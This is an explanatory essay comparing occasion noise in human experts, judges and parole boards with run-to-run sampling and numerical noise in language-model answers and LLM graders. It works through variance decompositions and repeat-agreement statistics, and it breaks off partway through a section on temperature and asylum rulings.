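# Occasion-to-occasion noise in human judgment compared with sampling noise in language models

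## How a person's judgment varies by occasion and a model's answer varies by run

Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgments of the same case on different occasions, when nothing relevant to the case has changed. Sampling noise is the variation in one language model's answers to identical input across runs, where a run is one complete answer generated from that input. The comparison matters in practice because researchers now use models for work that people used to do, such as coding text or standing in for survey respondents. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) discusses both uses at length.

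A loan officer might approve an application in March, then reject the same file in May when it reaches her under a new name. A model given exactly the same input twice might also approve the loan in one run and reject it in another. These reversals come about differently. By May the officer has read several hundred other files, she may be tired, and she may half remember the case. The model's second run starts in a fresh context, so its input contains nothing from the first answer.

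### Noise in human judgment

The term occasion noise comes from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgments that should be identical, and they call anyone who makes an assessment a judge. Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that bias is the average of the errors and noise is their variability.

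Kahneman and his co-authors divide the noise in a group of judges into parts, which Arnold Kling illustrates with baseball umpires in his review of their book for Econlib. In level noise, one umpire calls more close pitches strikes than another does, whatever the type of pitch. In pattern noise, one umpire tends to call a close fastball a strike and a close curveball a ball, while a colleague does the reverse. In occasion noise, an umpire who sees the same pitch twice may call it a ball once and a strike the other time.

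The book's scheme differs slightly from Kling's list. It places occasion noise inside pattern noise because a single round of judgments cannot separate them. If a usually lenient judge gives one burglar a harsh sentence, she may always react that way to burglars of this kind, or she may have had a bad morning. To find out which, she would have to judge the same case again. So the book splits pattern noise into stable pattern noise, which recurs whenever the judge sees the case, and occasion noise, which does not.

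Written as a sum, one judgment is the average judgment of that case, plus the judge's general level, plus the judge's lasting reaction to this case, plus whatever the occasion adds. If the last three terms vary independently of one another, their variances add. (A variance is the average squared distance from the mean; its square root, the standard deviation, is the measure of noise.) Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial that applies the book to cancer radiotherapy, give the sum for the two larger parts, system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². Splitting the pattern term gives

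system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise².

Because the components of system noise add as squares, a small component has little effect on the total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that judges sentencing the same offender differ with a level noise of 3 months, a stable pattern noise of 6 months and an occasion noise of 2 months. The squares are 9, 36 and 4, which add to 49, so system noise is 7 months. Removing occasion noise entirely would lower the total only to the square root of 45, about 6.7 months. Yet an occasion noise of 2 months still matters to a defendant whose judge is having a bad day.

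Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein think that occasion noise is typically the smallest of the three parts and stable pattern noise the largest, though they call this ordering tentative. Their book's better-known figures measure between-person variation, the differences among people's answers to one question, which doesn't show how steady each person is. When they had underwriters at an insurance company price the same cases, the median difference between two underwriters was 55%, where executives had expected about 10%, but each underwriter might have given exactly the same prices a week later.

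A single answer does not reveal noise. Kahneman told Newell (2021), in *Daniel Kahneman on the Problem Thornier Than Cognitive Bias*, that an observer can detect a psychological bias in one person's judgment but "cannot identify noise in a particular judgement." The observer needs a set of judgments, and to detect occasion noise, they must all come from the same person.

### How a model produces an answer

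It is easy to run a model again under identical conditions, and the source of the variation between runs is mostly known. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe how a model produces text in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a score for every token, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A separate piece of software, the decoder, then selects one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

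Temperature, written T, enters at the softmax. The probability of token i is

exp(zᵢ / T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j,

where z is the score. A low temperature stretches the gaps between scores and concentrates the probability on the leading token, while a high temperature evens the probabilities out. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-service system with four possible next steps and scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first four columns of numbers below are theirs. The last column adds the probability that two independent draws match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities.

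| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request | Two draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

The decoder lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and draws a random number in that range. If the number is 0.70, then at temperature 1 it falls in the second stretch, which runs from 0.637 to 0.839, and the system escalates the case. At temperature 0.5, with identical scores, the same number falls in the first stretch, and the system looks up the order.

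The random number used in sampling comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that returns the same sequence whenever it starts from the same setting, called a seed. With the same weights, input, arithmetic and seed, a model gives the same sampled answer. An experimenter can't recreate the same conditions so exactly for a loan officer. Researchers usually let the seed vary because they want to measure the spread of answers.

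### One early word and the rest of the answer

Each token a model selects becomes part of the input for the next one, so small differences between runs can grow. If two runs match at each step with probability 0.99, the chance that they stay identical over 500 tokens is 0.99 to the power 500, which is under 1%. Most of this variation is harmless, since two differently worded answers can both approve the same loan. Studies of repeatability therefore usually compare the final choice or number rather than the text.

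Some tokens affect a model's final answer far more than others. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took single answers from GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old, and swapped in other likely tokens at each position. They generated many new continuations from each token and recorded how the distribution of final answers changed. They called a token that shifts the distribution sharply a forking token. For example, a model asked to name the British head of state goes on to answer Queen Elizabeth if it has generated "the current year is 2021", but King Charles if the year is 2024. Other forking tokens were less intuitive, including punctuation marks and the choice between "that" and "who". In one trivia question, the correct answer remained the most likely until the 34th token, when the distribution abruptly concentrated on a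 wrong name.

Reasoning models generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which gives their runs many more points at which to diverge. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, sampled 64 chains for each of 60 competition mathematics problems from two small open models. They cut each chain at the first "Alternatively" and had the model answer from that opening step alone. On problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes missed, final accuracy was 40% lower when the opening step pointed to a wrong answer. Because a confusing problem could spoil both the opening and the ending, they also took a correct worked solution, changed its result by 1 or by 10, and had the models continue from it as the opening step. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for one model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for the other. The experiment does not settle whether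 larger models recover better from a bad start.

A later paper, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026), tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically moved from a series of temporary guesses to one stable, high-confidence answer, often within a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps left the probability of that answer unchanged. If that is right, two runs that give different answers have usually diverged before that point, and the steps after it add variation only in wording.

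A single run therefore shows only one of many possible paths. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that one sampled chain of thought is not enough to explain a reasoning model's decision. They study such decisions by regenerating the rest of the chain many times from a chosen point. Their argument closely resembles Kahneman's remark about single judgments.

### Variation at temperature zero

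Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling noise. The softmax divides by the temperature, so software handles zero as a special case and always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling. This is called greedy decoding. Identical inputs should then produce identical outputs, but on hosted models they often do not.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. With two significant digits, adding 1.0, 0.04 and 0.04 from left to right gives 1.0, because 1.04 rounds to 1.0 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.08, which rounds to 1.1. A model performs a vast number of such additions for each token. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can reverse their order, and the runs diverge from there.

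Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect in four small open models. They ran each model at temperature zero under twelve setups that differed in the type and number of graphics processors and in batch size, the number of requests processed together. In one case, two answers diverged at a word where one setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a competition mathematics exam had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. This is equivalent to fewer than three of the exam's 30 questions, and on a set of 500 easier problems the standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on the exam was effectively zero in all four models.

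Yuan and colleagues deliberately changed the hardware, but a customer who sends the same prompt twice to the same service changes nothing, and rounding alone does not explain why the additions would happen in a different order. In September 2025, Horace He attributed the change to server load in a post for *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. The load varies, and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together, varies with it (quoted in Willison, 2025). The additions for a request processed with thirty others are grouped differently from those for a request processed alone. Horace He rejected the explanation many engineers had given, that some calculations on a parallel processor unpredictably finish before others. The team wrote replacement routines whose results do not depend on the batch and used them to run an open model deterministically.

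The diagnosis has since held up. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes variation at temperature zero to numerical causes rather than random ones, and reports that batching can flip nearly tied tokens. Operators have begun to adopt batch-independent routines in their serving software, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). Even so, an outside user of a commercial model generally cannot tell which routines the provider runs, or whether the provider has changed the model since last week. Studies that report "temperature zero" may therefore still contain this numerical noise, even though they have switched off the deliberate random draw. In one respect, this remaining noise is the part of a model's variation that most resembles a person's, because it depends on circumstances unrelated to the question, in this case how busy the server was.

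### Sampling noise and context sensitivity

A model's answer can also change because the wording, order or surrounding text of its input changed, which is called context sensitivity. Lin cites work in which models' moral judgments shifted markedly when researchers relabelled "Case 1" as "(A)". The two versions ask the same question, but they are different inputs, so the model computes different scores for every following token. A model with no sampling noise would answer each version the same way on every run, but it could still give opposite answers to the two versions. Test design in psychology already distinguishes these two kinds of variation. Lin explains that test-retest consistency concerns repeated administrations of one form, while parallel-forms equivalence concerns different versions with the same meaning.

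In deployed products, the effect of a changed input is easy to mistake for sampling noise. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a system may assemble the model's input from stored memory, retrieved documents and the current date. A user who types the same question on two days may then get different answers and attribute the difference to randomness, even though the model received a different input each time.

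For a model, sampling noise and context sensitivity can be measured separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model approves a loan in 90% of runs when the file uses one label and in 50% when it uses the other. The variance of a yes-or-no answer with probability p is p(1 − p), so the variance is 0.09 with the first label and 0.25 with the second. The average of these, 0.17, is the sampling noise. The approval rates, 0.9 and 0.5, have a variance of 0.04 around their mean of 0.7, and this is the context sensitivity. The two add up to 0.21, the variance of all the answers pooled (0.7 × 0.3).

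For the loan officer, only the 0.21 is observable. She is never in exactly the same state twice, because by the second occasion she has slept differently, read other files that morning and aged two months. No experiment can therefore ask her the same question twice in the same state. Human occasion noise thus mixes what would count in a model as sampling noise with what would count as context sensitivity, and nobody knows the proportions. Sibony gave McKinsey Quarterly the everyday example of a manager who rates an employee while in a better mood than on other days. A second rating cannot show whether that manager's judgment would vary at all if the state were repeated exactly.

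Variation in a person's judgment counts as occasion noise when its cause has no bearing on the case. In an example Kahneman gave Newell, a fingerprint analyst who sees only the print and decides "match" one day and "inconclusive" another shows noise, whereas an analyst who changes her mind after hearing what the ballistics evidence suggests shows bias. Variation caused by tiredness is noise, and so would be variation caused by the order in which unrelated files arrived. A model tested repeatedly on one identical input therefore faces an easier test than a person does. A closer counterpart to occasion noise would also include the variation in a model's answers when irrelevant parts of its input change.

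### Two measures of steadiness

Studies of people often report a test-retest correlation, the correlation across people between scores on a first and a second occasion. Suppose each score is a stable part, the same both times, plus an occasion part that is independent from one time to the next and equally variable on both. The two scores then share only the stable part, so their covariance equals the stable variance, and dividing by the variance of a single score gives

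r = stable variance / (stable variance + occasion variance).

In the earlier sentencing example, many judges sentence the same offender twice. Their lasting differences, level and stable pattern together, have a variance of 9 + 36 = 45, and occasion noise adds 4, so the correlation r is 45/49, or about 0.92. A second group of judges think more alike, with a level noise of 1 month and a stable pattern noise of 2 months. Occasion noise is still 2 months. The stable variance drops to 5 and r to 5/9, or about 0.56. The correlation is more than a third lower because the judges differ less from one another, even though each judge is as inconsistent as before.

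The test-retest correlation r is awkward to apply to models because one model tested twice has no stable differences between people to measure. Instead, r has to be calculated across something else, such as a list of questions or a set of assigned characters. The result then depends on how much those questions or characters differ, and it is not on the same scale as a correlation across people.

For a choice between two options, repeat agreement is simpler. It is the probability that two answers by the same person or model to the same question match. If one option comes up with probability p, both answers take that option with probability p × p, and both take the other with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), so

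repeat agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

With p = 0.95 this is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905. Run backwards, an agreement of exactly 90% corresponds to p of about 0.947.

| Probability of the dominant answer | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 |

Repeat agreement on a choice between two options cannot fall below one half, so 58% agreement is little better than a coin toss. The dominant share is the fraction of repeated answers that match the most frequent one, and it estimates p directly. Some papers report it as "response stability" or "stability". A model with 95% stability and a person with 90% repeat agreement are about equally steady, though a reader comparing the two numbers would conclude otherwise. The dominant share also tends to overestimate p when it is calculated from only a few answers.

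The conversion assumes that all the questions are equally hard to call and that the two answers are independent, and real data can break both assumptions. A respondent who is perfectly consistent on 80% of questions and tosses a coin on the other 20% has an average agreement of 0.80 + 0.10 = 90%. Someone who wavers equally on every question and gives her dominant answer about 95% of the time has the same agreement, but the first respondent's average dominant share is only 90%. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a model when each run starts in a fresh context. A person who recognises the case and repeats her earlier answer will agree with herself more often than her p would predict, and we can't tell from the agreement figure alone how much is due to memory and how much to steadiness.

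## Experts and model graders given the same case again

Retesting people requires a long gap and some disguise to limit the effect of memory. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) first gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. About seven months later, 72 of these examiners took a second test of 25 pairs, all from their own first test, and nobody told them that the pairs were repeats.

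Each pair consisted of a latent print, the kind people leave by accident at a crime scene, and an exemplar, a print taken deliberately from a known person. The examiner first decided whether the latent held enough detail to be useful. If it did, she saw the exemplar and chose individualization (the same finger made both prints), exclusion (different fingers made them) or inconclusive. The researchers knew which pairs were mated (from the same finger) and which were nonmated (from different fingers). To make the nonmated pairs hard to tell apart from mated ones, they chose similar-looking prints from searches of an FBI database covering more than 58 million people.

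### Fingerprint examiners after seven months

Examiners repeated 89.1% of their individualizations. They repeated 90.1% of their exclusions according to Ulery and colleagues' summary, though the printed counts (426 of 470) give 90.6%. Agreement across all outcomes was 90.0% on mated pairs in the summary (90.3% from the counts) and 85.9% on nonmated pairs. In the counts below, "no conclusion" mostly means an inconclusive comparison or a latent the examiner rejected as useless.

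| First decision | Later: individualization | Later: exclusion | Later: no conclusion | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mated pairs, individualization (265) | 236 | 9 | 20 | 89.1% |
| Mated pairs, no conclusion (527) | 33 | 15 | 479 | 90.9% |
| Nonmated pairs, exclusion (470) | 0 | 426 | 44 | 90.6% |
| Nonmated pairs, no conclusion (175) | 0 | 47 | 128 | 73.1% |

Nearly every change was to or from "no conclusion", including all 91 changes on nonmated pairs and 68 of the 77 on mated pairs. Only nine of the 265 individualizations became exclusions.

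These counts leave out pairs that an examiner got wrong the first time, which the researchers retested separately. The first test produced six false positives, in which an examiner attributed prints from different fingers to the same finger. Four of these pairs went back to the examiners who had made the mistake, and none of them repeated it, though four cases are too few to show that such errors never recur. False negatives, in which an examiner excluded prints that matched, were much more common. Examiners saw 226 of these pairs again and repeated the error on 68, or 30.1%. They called 97 inconclusive, correctly individualized 47 and rejected the other 14 latents as having no value. False negatives made up 6.3% of decisions on mated pairs in the first test, and including them in that proportion lowers agreement on mated pairs from 90.3% to roughly 86.5%.

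The examiners repeated 30.1% of their false negatives, which is between what pure bias and pure noise would produce. If the errors were all bias, they would have repeated every one. If each error were an accident equally likely on any pair, they would have repeated only about 9%, their overall false negative rate. Some pairs are evidently easier to get wrong, since Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would make the same error on the same pair 19% of the time. Some examiners also exclude too readily in general, which probably explains much of the gap between 19% and 30.1%. A second examiner would therefore catch more false negatives (81%) than the first examiner would by rechecking her own work months later (69.9%).

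### Why the changes cluster on borderline prints

The amount of usable detail in a print varies continuously, but an examiner has to put it into one of a few categories, with no numerical rule for where the lines fall. Suppose, to simplify, that she individualizes when she finds at least ten matching details. She reaches the same conclusion whether she counts eighteen or twenty-two in a pair, but if a pair has about ten, she may count nine in March and eleven in October and change her conclusion. Ulery and colleagues offer a similar explanation for most of the changed decisions, and they cite earlier work in which examiners marked different numbers of details in the same print on a retest.

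Their data fit the explanation well. Examiners repeated 93% of their decisions that a latent was good enough for individualization and 85% of their decisions that it had no value, but only 55% of their decisions in the middle category, that it was good enough only for exclusion. Everyone in the first test had agreed about whether to individualize on 257 of 389 mated pairs. Retested examiners changed their minds on 2 of those pairs and on 44 of the other 132. Examiners were also less consistent on pairs they had found harder. They repeated 92% of the individualizations they had rated as obvious, easy or of medium difficulty, and 69% of those they had rated difficult or very difficult.

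The seven-month gap seems to have mattered little. In 900 cases during the first test, an examiner happened to see the same latent twice, typically a week apart. The two decisions about whether it was good enough for individualization matched 92.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% after seven months. Forgetting and any gradual change in an examiner's standards would both lower the later figure, but it was only 2.5 points lower. These figures cover only this preliminary decision. Nobody measured how often examiners reach the same conclusion when they repeat a full comparison after a few days.

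On nonmated pairs, examiners disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70% as often as with a colleague's. For a yes-or-no decision, the chance that two answers differ is twice the variance, so occasion noise made up about 70% of the squared system noise on these pairs. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein expected it to be the smallest part. Examiners may have fewer lasting differences between them than underwriters do because they share training and a procedure.

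These rates do not apply directly to casework. The researchers chose difficult pairs and did not let examiners revisit earlier decisions. In a laboratory, an examiner usually has hours or days to reconsider, and a colleague may check the result.

### Programmers and pathologists

People can look much less consistent when the answer is a number. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen asked seven experienced software consultants how many hours they would need for various changes to a web-based database system. The consultants made 20 estimates in each of three half-day sessions, held about a month apart. Six tasks appeared twice, in different sessions, and the other 48 appeared once. The researchers assumed that the consultants would not notice the repeats.

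The change between a consultant's two estimates for a task is the larger divided by the smaller, minus one, so 10 hours followed by 15 counts as 50%. Over the 42 pairs of estimates, the median change was 50% and the mean was 71%. One consultant estimated 80 hours for a task and later 30 for the same task. Each of the seven consultants doubled or halved their estimate for at least one task. The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7, but the estimates ranged from 1 hour to 80, so they would correlate as long as the consultants could tell a big job from a small one.

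The sample was only seven consultants, and Grimstad and Jørgensen had picked six of them because they had been especially accurate or inaccurate in an earlier experiment. Still, the differences are too large to dismiss as rounding. Even when the researchers compared the totals of each consultant's six estimates, which let some of the errors cancel, the inconsistency fell only from 50% to 36%.

Pathologists, like fingerprint examiners, choose between categories, and their retest figures are similar. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a worldwide training programme in which pathologists judged what percentage of tumour cells carried the protein PD-L1. They read the same 15 samples on two days, which gave 4,441 repeated readings. The same pathologist reached the same result both times in 95.9% of cases when the cutoff for a positive result was 1% of cells, and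 in 91.4% when it was 50%. Memory may have raised both figures, because the two readings took place within one short programme.

Agreement varies more between diagnoses than between those cutoffs. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* summarizes earlier research in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies months later. They agreed with their own diagnosis on 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) and 53% of cases of benign tissue with atypia (cells that look abnormal but are not cancer). Their average agreement would therefore depend heavily on how many biopsies of each kind they re-read.

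### Model graders scoring the same item again

Developers increasingly use language models as graders, to mark essays or score other models' output. Researchers can give a model the same case again without disguising it, as long as they start a fresh context each time, because the model then has no record of its earlier judgment.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (June 2026), Yagubyan tested two small and now dated OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Each model scored two answers to each of 29 questions from 1 to 10, 50 times at temperature 1.0. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in scores, and differences between runs on the same question accounted for the other 44.7%. Yagubyan interprets this as almost as much noise as real signal.

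That ratio depends heavily on which answers the models had to score. Yagubyan chose answers that were all good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so average scores had little room to differ between questions. The variance within a question was 0.359, a standard deviation of 0.60 points, which puts the variance between questions at about 0.44. If the answers had ranged from poor to excellent and the variance between questions had been 4, the same 0.359 would have been 8% of the total. The 55.3% is also not all real signal, because if a grader underrates the same answer in every run, its mistake counts as a difference between questions.

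Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used a much larger set of essays and found a noise share close to the invented 8%. Twelve models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each at temperature 0.7. The essays covered the whole range of human marks, and variation between runs made up 7.8% of the variance. On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, this is a standard deviation of about 43 points, or 4% of the range, compared with nearly 7% for Yagubyan's graders. The share of variance due to re-running was almost six times as large in Yagubyan's experiment as in Sunkavalli's, but the standard deviation, relative to the scale, was only about one and a half times as large.

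Because every model graded every essay several times, Sunkavalli could also separate the parts of system noise that Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish.

| Source of variance in essay scores | Counterpart in people | Share of all variance |
|---|---|---|
| Some models are harsher than others | Level noise | 16.7% |
| A model has a lasting reaction to certain essays or topics | Stable pattern noise | 15.3% |
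| The same model scores the same essay again | Occasion noise | 7.8% |

The remaining 60% came from the essays and their topics. Sampling noise was thus about a fifth of the squared system noise, compared with 70% for occasion noise among fingerprint examiners on nonmated pairs. The contrast reflects how much the members of each group differ from one another as much as how consistent each member is. Twelve models from four companies may have less in common than people trained in one profession.

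Much of the sampling noise came from the temperature setting. When Sunkavalli repeated part of the grading at temperature zero, between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance disappeared, depending on the model. How harshly each model graded barely changed. At temperature 0.7, the most lenient model marked 30 points above the human reference on average, and the harshest marked 189 points below it. Grading an essay repeatedly with the harshest model gives a very steady mark that is still far too low.

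In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for models in the German public sector (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), scores also varied less across runs of one grader than across different graders. GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. The scores still varied, presumably because of numerical noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation for a single item was between 0.043 and 0.054 across runs, and between 0.100 and 0.221 across three different grading models.

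How often repeated scores match exactly varies a good deal from one task to another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a model graded 312 attempts to read tables out of documents, three times each. All three scores were identical for 68.6% of the attempts. Each table had eight attempts, and the same attempt or attempts came top every time for only 16 of the 39 tables. A developer who kept the top-scoring attempt would often have kept a different one after a second grading. Scores were steadier in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), where a model read 11,020 written comments from fans and predicted the rating each fan would give. All three runs gave the same rating for 80.9% of the comments, and nearly all the rest differed by a single point.

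### Setting the graders beside the examiners

The table lists the figures that come closest to one another, with the conditions under which each arose.

| Who answered | What they judged | Answers per item | Gap and memory | Two answers matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 examiners (Ulery and colleagues) | Mated prints | 2 | About 7 months, not told | 90% |
| The same examiners | Nonmated prints | 2 | About 7 months, not told | 85.9% |
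| Pathologists (*Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*) | Lung tumour samples, 50% cutoff | 2 | Two days, may have remembered | 91.4% |
| One model (*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*) | Fans' comments, numerical rating | 3 | No memory | 87% |
| One model (*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*) | Attempts to read tables, numerical score | 3 | No memory | 76% to 81% |
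| Two models (Yagubyan) | Which of two close answers is better | 50 | No memory | About 79% |

The last figure needs a conversion. Besides scoring the answers, Yagubyan's two models picked the better answer in each pair, or declared a tie, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of their verdicts differed from the model's most frequent one. The rate was 2.9% on 14 steady questions and 23.6% on the other 15. Converting each group's rate into the chance that two verdicts on the same question agree, then averaging, gives about 79% if ties are rare.

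The right-hand column does not show that people are steadier than models, because the tasks differed. Although the fingerprints were difficult, everyone agreed on an answer for two thirds of the mated pairs, whereas Yagubyan looked for answers of nearly equal quality. Numerical scores can also differ in many more ways than judgments with three possible outcomes. And an unsure examiner can answer "inconclusive", so her doubt rarely shows up as a reversal, while a grader choosing between two answers has less room to do this.

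Some of the models' inconsistency in these paired comparisons may not be sampling noise either. Yagubyan shuffled which answer came first from run to run, so the input varied. A grader that always preferred the first answer would change its verdict about half the time, even with no random sampling. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1 mini still gave mixed verdicts on 7 of the 29 questions, including one that split evenly. Yagubyan attributes this to numerical effects in the hosted service. If the shuffling continued in those runs, as it seems to have, an order effect could produce the same result.

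The distribution of changes across items is easier to compare than their overall rate, because in both groups the changes are concentrated on a minority of items. GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on 8 of the 29 questions, but on another 8 more than a fifth of its verdicts went against the majority. If every verdict had the same 13.6% chance of differing, fewer than one question in a thousand would get 50 identical verdicts. Fifty runs are enough to estimate how much a model varies on a single question, but two answers from an examiner show only whether they matched, so the clustering in the fingerprint data appears only when many examiners are pooled.

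No experiment described here repeated a model's grading after seven months. A hosted model may well have a new version by then. Sunkavalli compared five older models with their successors on the same essays, and the average mark changed by 19 to 133 points in every comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average mark was 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5's, a difference of about three times the standard deviation between runs of one model. Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study, so its grading of the Portuguese essays has no English counterpart.

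## Judges, and models asked the same legal question twenty times

Court archives usually hold only one decision per judge per case, so they can't show whether a judge would decide the same case differently on another occasion. Researchers can't return the same burglary to a judge's caseload seven months later, as Ulery and colleagues did with pairs of fingerprints given to examiners. When a prisoner returns to a parole board, he has served more time and his file has changed, so a different decision may not be noise.

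Researchers work around this by looking for circumstances that should not affect a ruling, such as the weather. If hearings fall on hot and cool days by chance, the cases heard in each kind of weather should be alike on average, so any difference in how often judges grant requests has to come from the weather or something that accompanies it. Most disputes about these studies are over whether the cases really fell by chance.

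Even a sound study of this kind detects only part of a judge's occasion noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge would approve 40 of 100 requests on cool days and 35 of the same 100 on hot days. The heat may have led her only to refuse five requests she would otherwise have approved. Or it may have led her to refuse 20 she would have approved and approve 15 she would have refused. That would be 35 changed decisions, but the archive would show only the net drop of five. The study also can't detect the effect of a quarrel she had at breakfast, because there is no public record of it to compare with her rulings.

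### Parole rulings and meal breaks

The best-known of these studies, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli parole judges over 50 days. Most were on prisoners' requests for release, and the rest were on requests to change the terms of parole or imprisonment. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two breaks, for a late-morning snack and for lunch, which split the day into three sessions. Judges ruled for the applicant about 65% of the time at the start of each session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after a break.

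The drop remained after Danziger and colleagues controlled for the seriousness of the crime, the time served, earlier imprisonments and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. They suggested that deciding one case after another tires judges, who then tend to refuse because it leaves things as they are. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and refusals 5.2, which fits the idea that refusing is easier.

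Their conclusion depends on the order of cases being arbitrary. They argued that it was, because judges chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next cases, and the order depended mostly on when each prisoner's attorney arrived. The attorneys waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, disputed this after interviewing attorneys and a parole judge and collecting 227 more decisions. They learned that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without an attorney usually went last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners who had one. This would produce some decline even if no judge ever tired, but it could not produce all of it. If only representation mattered, the success rate would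 stay between 15% and 35% throughout the session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for representation, but Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not report whether it was still as large.

Glöckner's own objection begins with the size of the effect. The odds of success (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) are 1.86 at a 65% success rate and 0.05 at a 5% rate, a ratio of 35. This is a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, the unit psychologists use to compare experiments. When 23 laboratories jointly tried to reproduce the effect of mental depletion, which Danziger and colleagues had offered as an explanation, they found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. Lakens (2017) also found the size of the drop surprising, in *Impossibly hungry judges*.

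Glöckner then simulated a judge who never tires and makes no mistakes. She has a rough time limit for each session, and if the next case looks too long to fit, she takes her break first. Because favourable rulings take longer, she postpones more of them. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Favourable cases make up 36% of all cases, so only about 13% of the cases she could still hear would end in the prisoner's favour. She starts the next session with the postponed cases, which raises the success rate at that point. The simulated curve resembles the real one in shape and size, although this judge would decide each case the same way at any hour.

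The simulated decline depends on judges being able to guess how long the next case will take. Glöckner thinks they might be able to do this from the amount of paper in the file or the presence of an attorney. When he removed this foresight, the decline disappeared. A smaller decline of roughly 15% appeared when he dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original researchers had, and let successive rulings resemble each other slightly.

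Newer data suggest a real but smaller effect. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes two of the original researchers, adds 804 rulings from the same parole setting and keeps the cases at the end of each session. The success rate fell from 60% to around 30% over a session, roughly half the original drop. Represented and unrepresented prisoners, analysed separately, both fared worse as a session went on. Meier and colleagues also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges aimed for a fixed session length.

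Some doubt remains about how the order of cases was set. In the 2011 paper, the order depended on when attorneys arrived, but in the later data only about 40% of prisoners had an attorney. Meier and colleagues report that, according to officials, the prison service set the order at random, and that late vans sometimes changed it. They also mention research by Plonsky and colleagues in which asylum judges were less likely to approve applicants seen earlier in the day, the opposite of the parole pattern.

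### Hot days and lost football games

Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, examined about 207,000 American asylum cases from 2000 to 2004 and reported that a 10°F rise in outdoor temperature on the day reduced favourable decisions by 6.55%. The average approval rate was about one in six, so this relative reduction was a drop of 1.075 percentage points.

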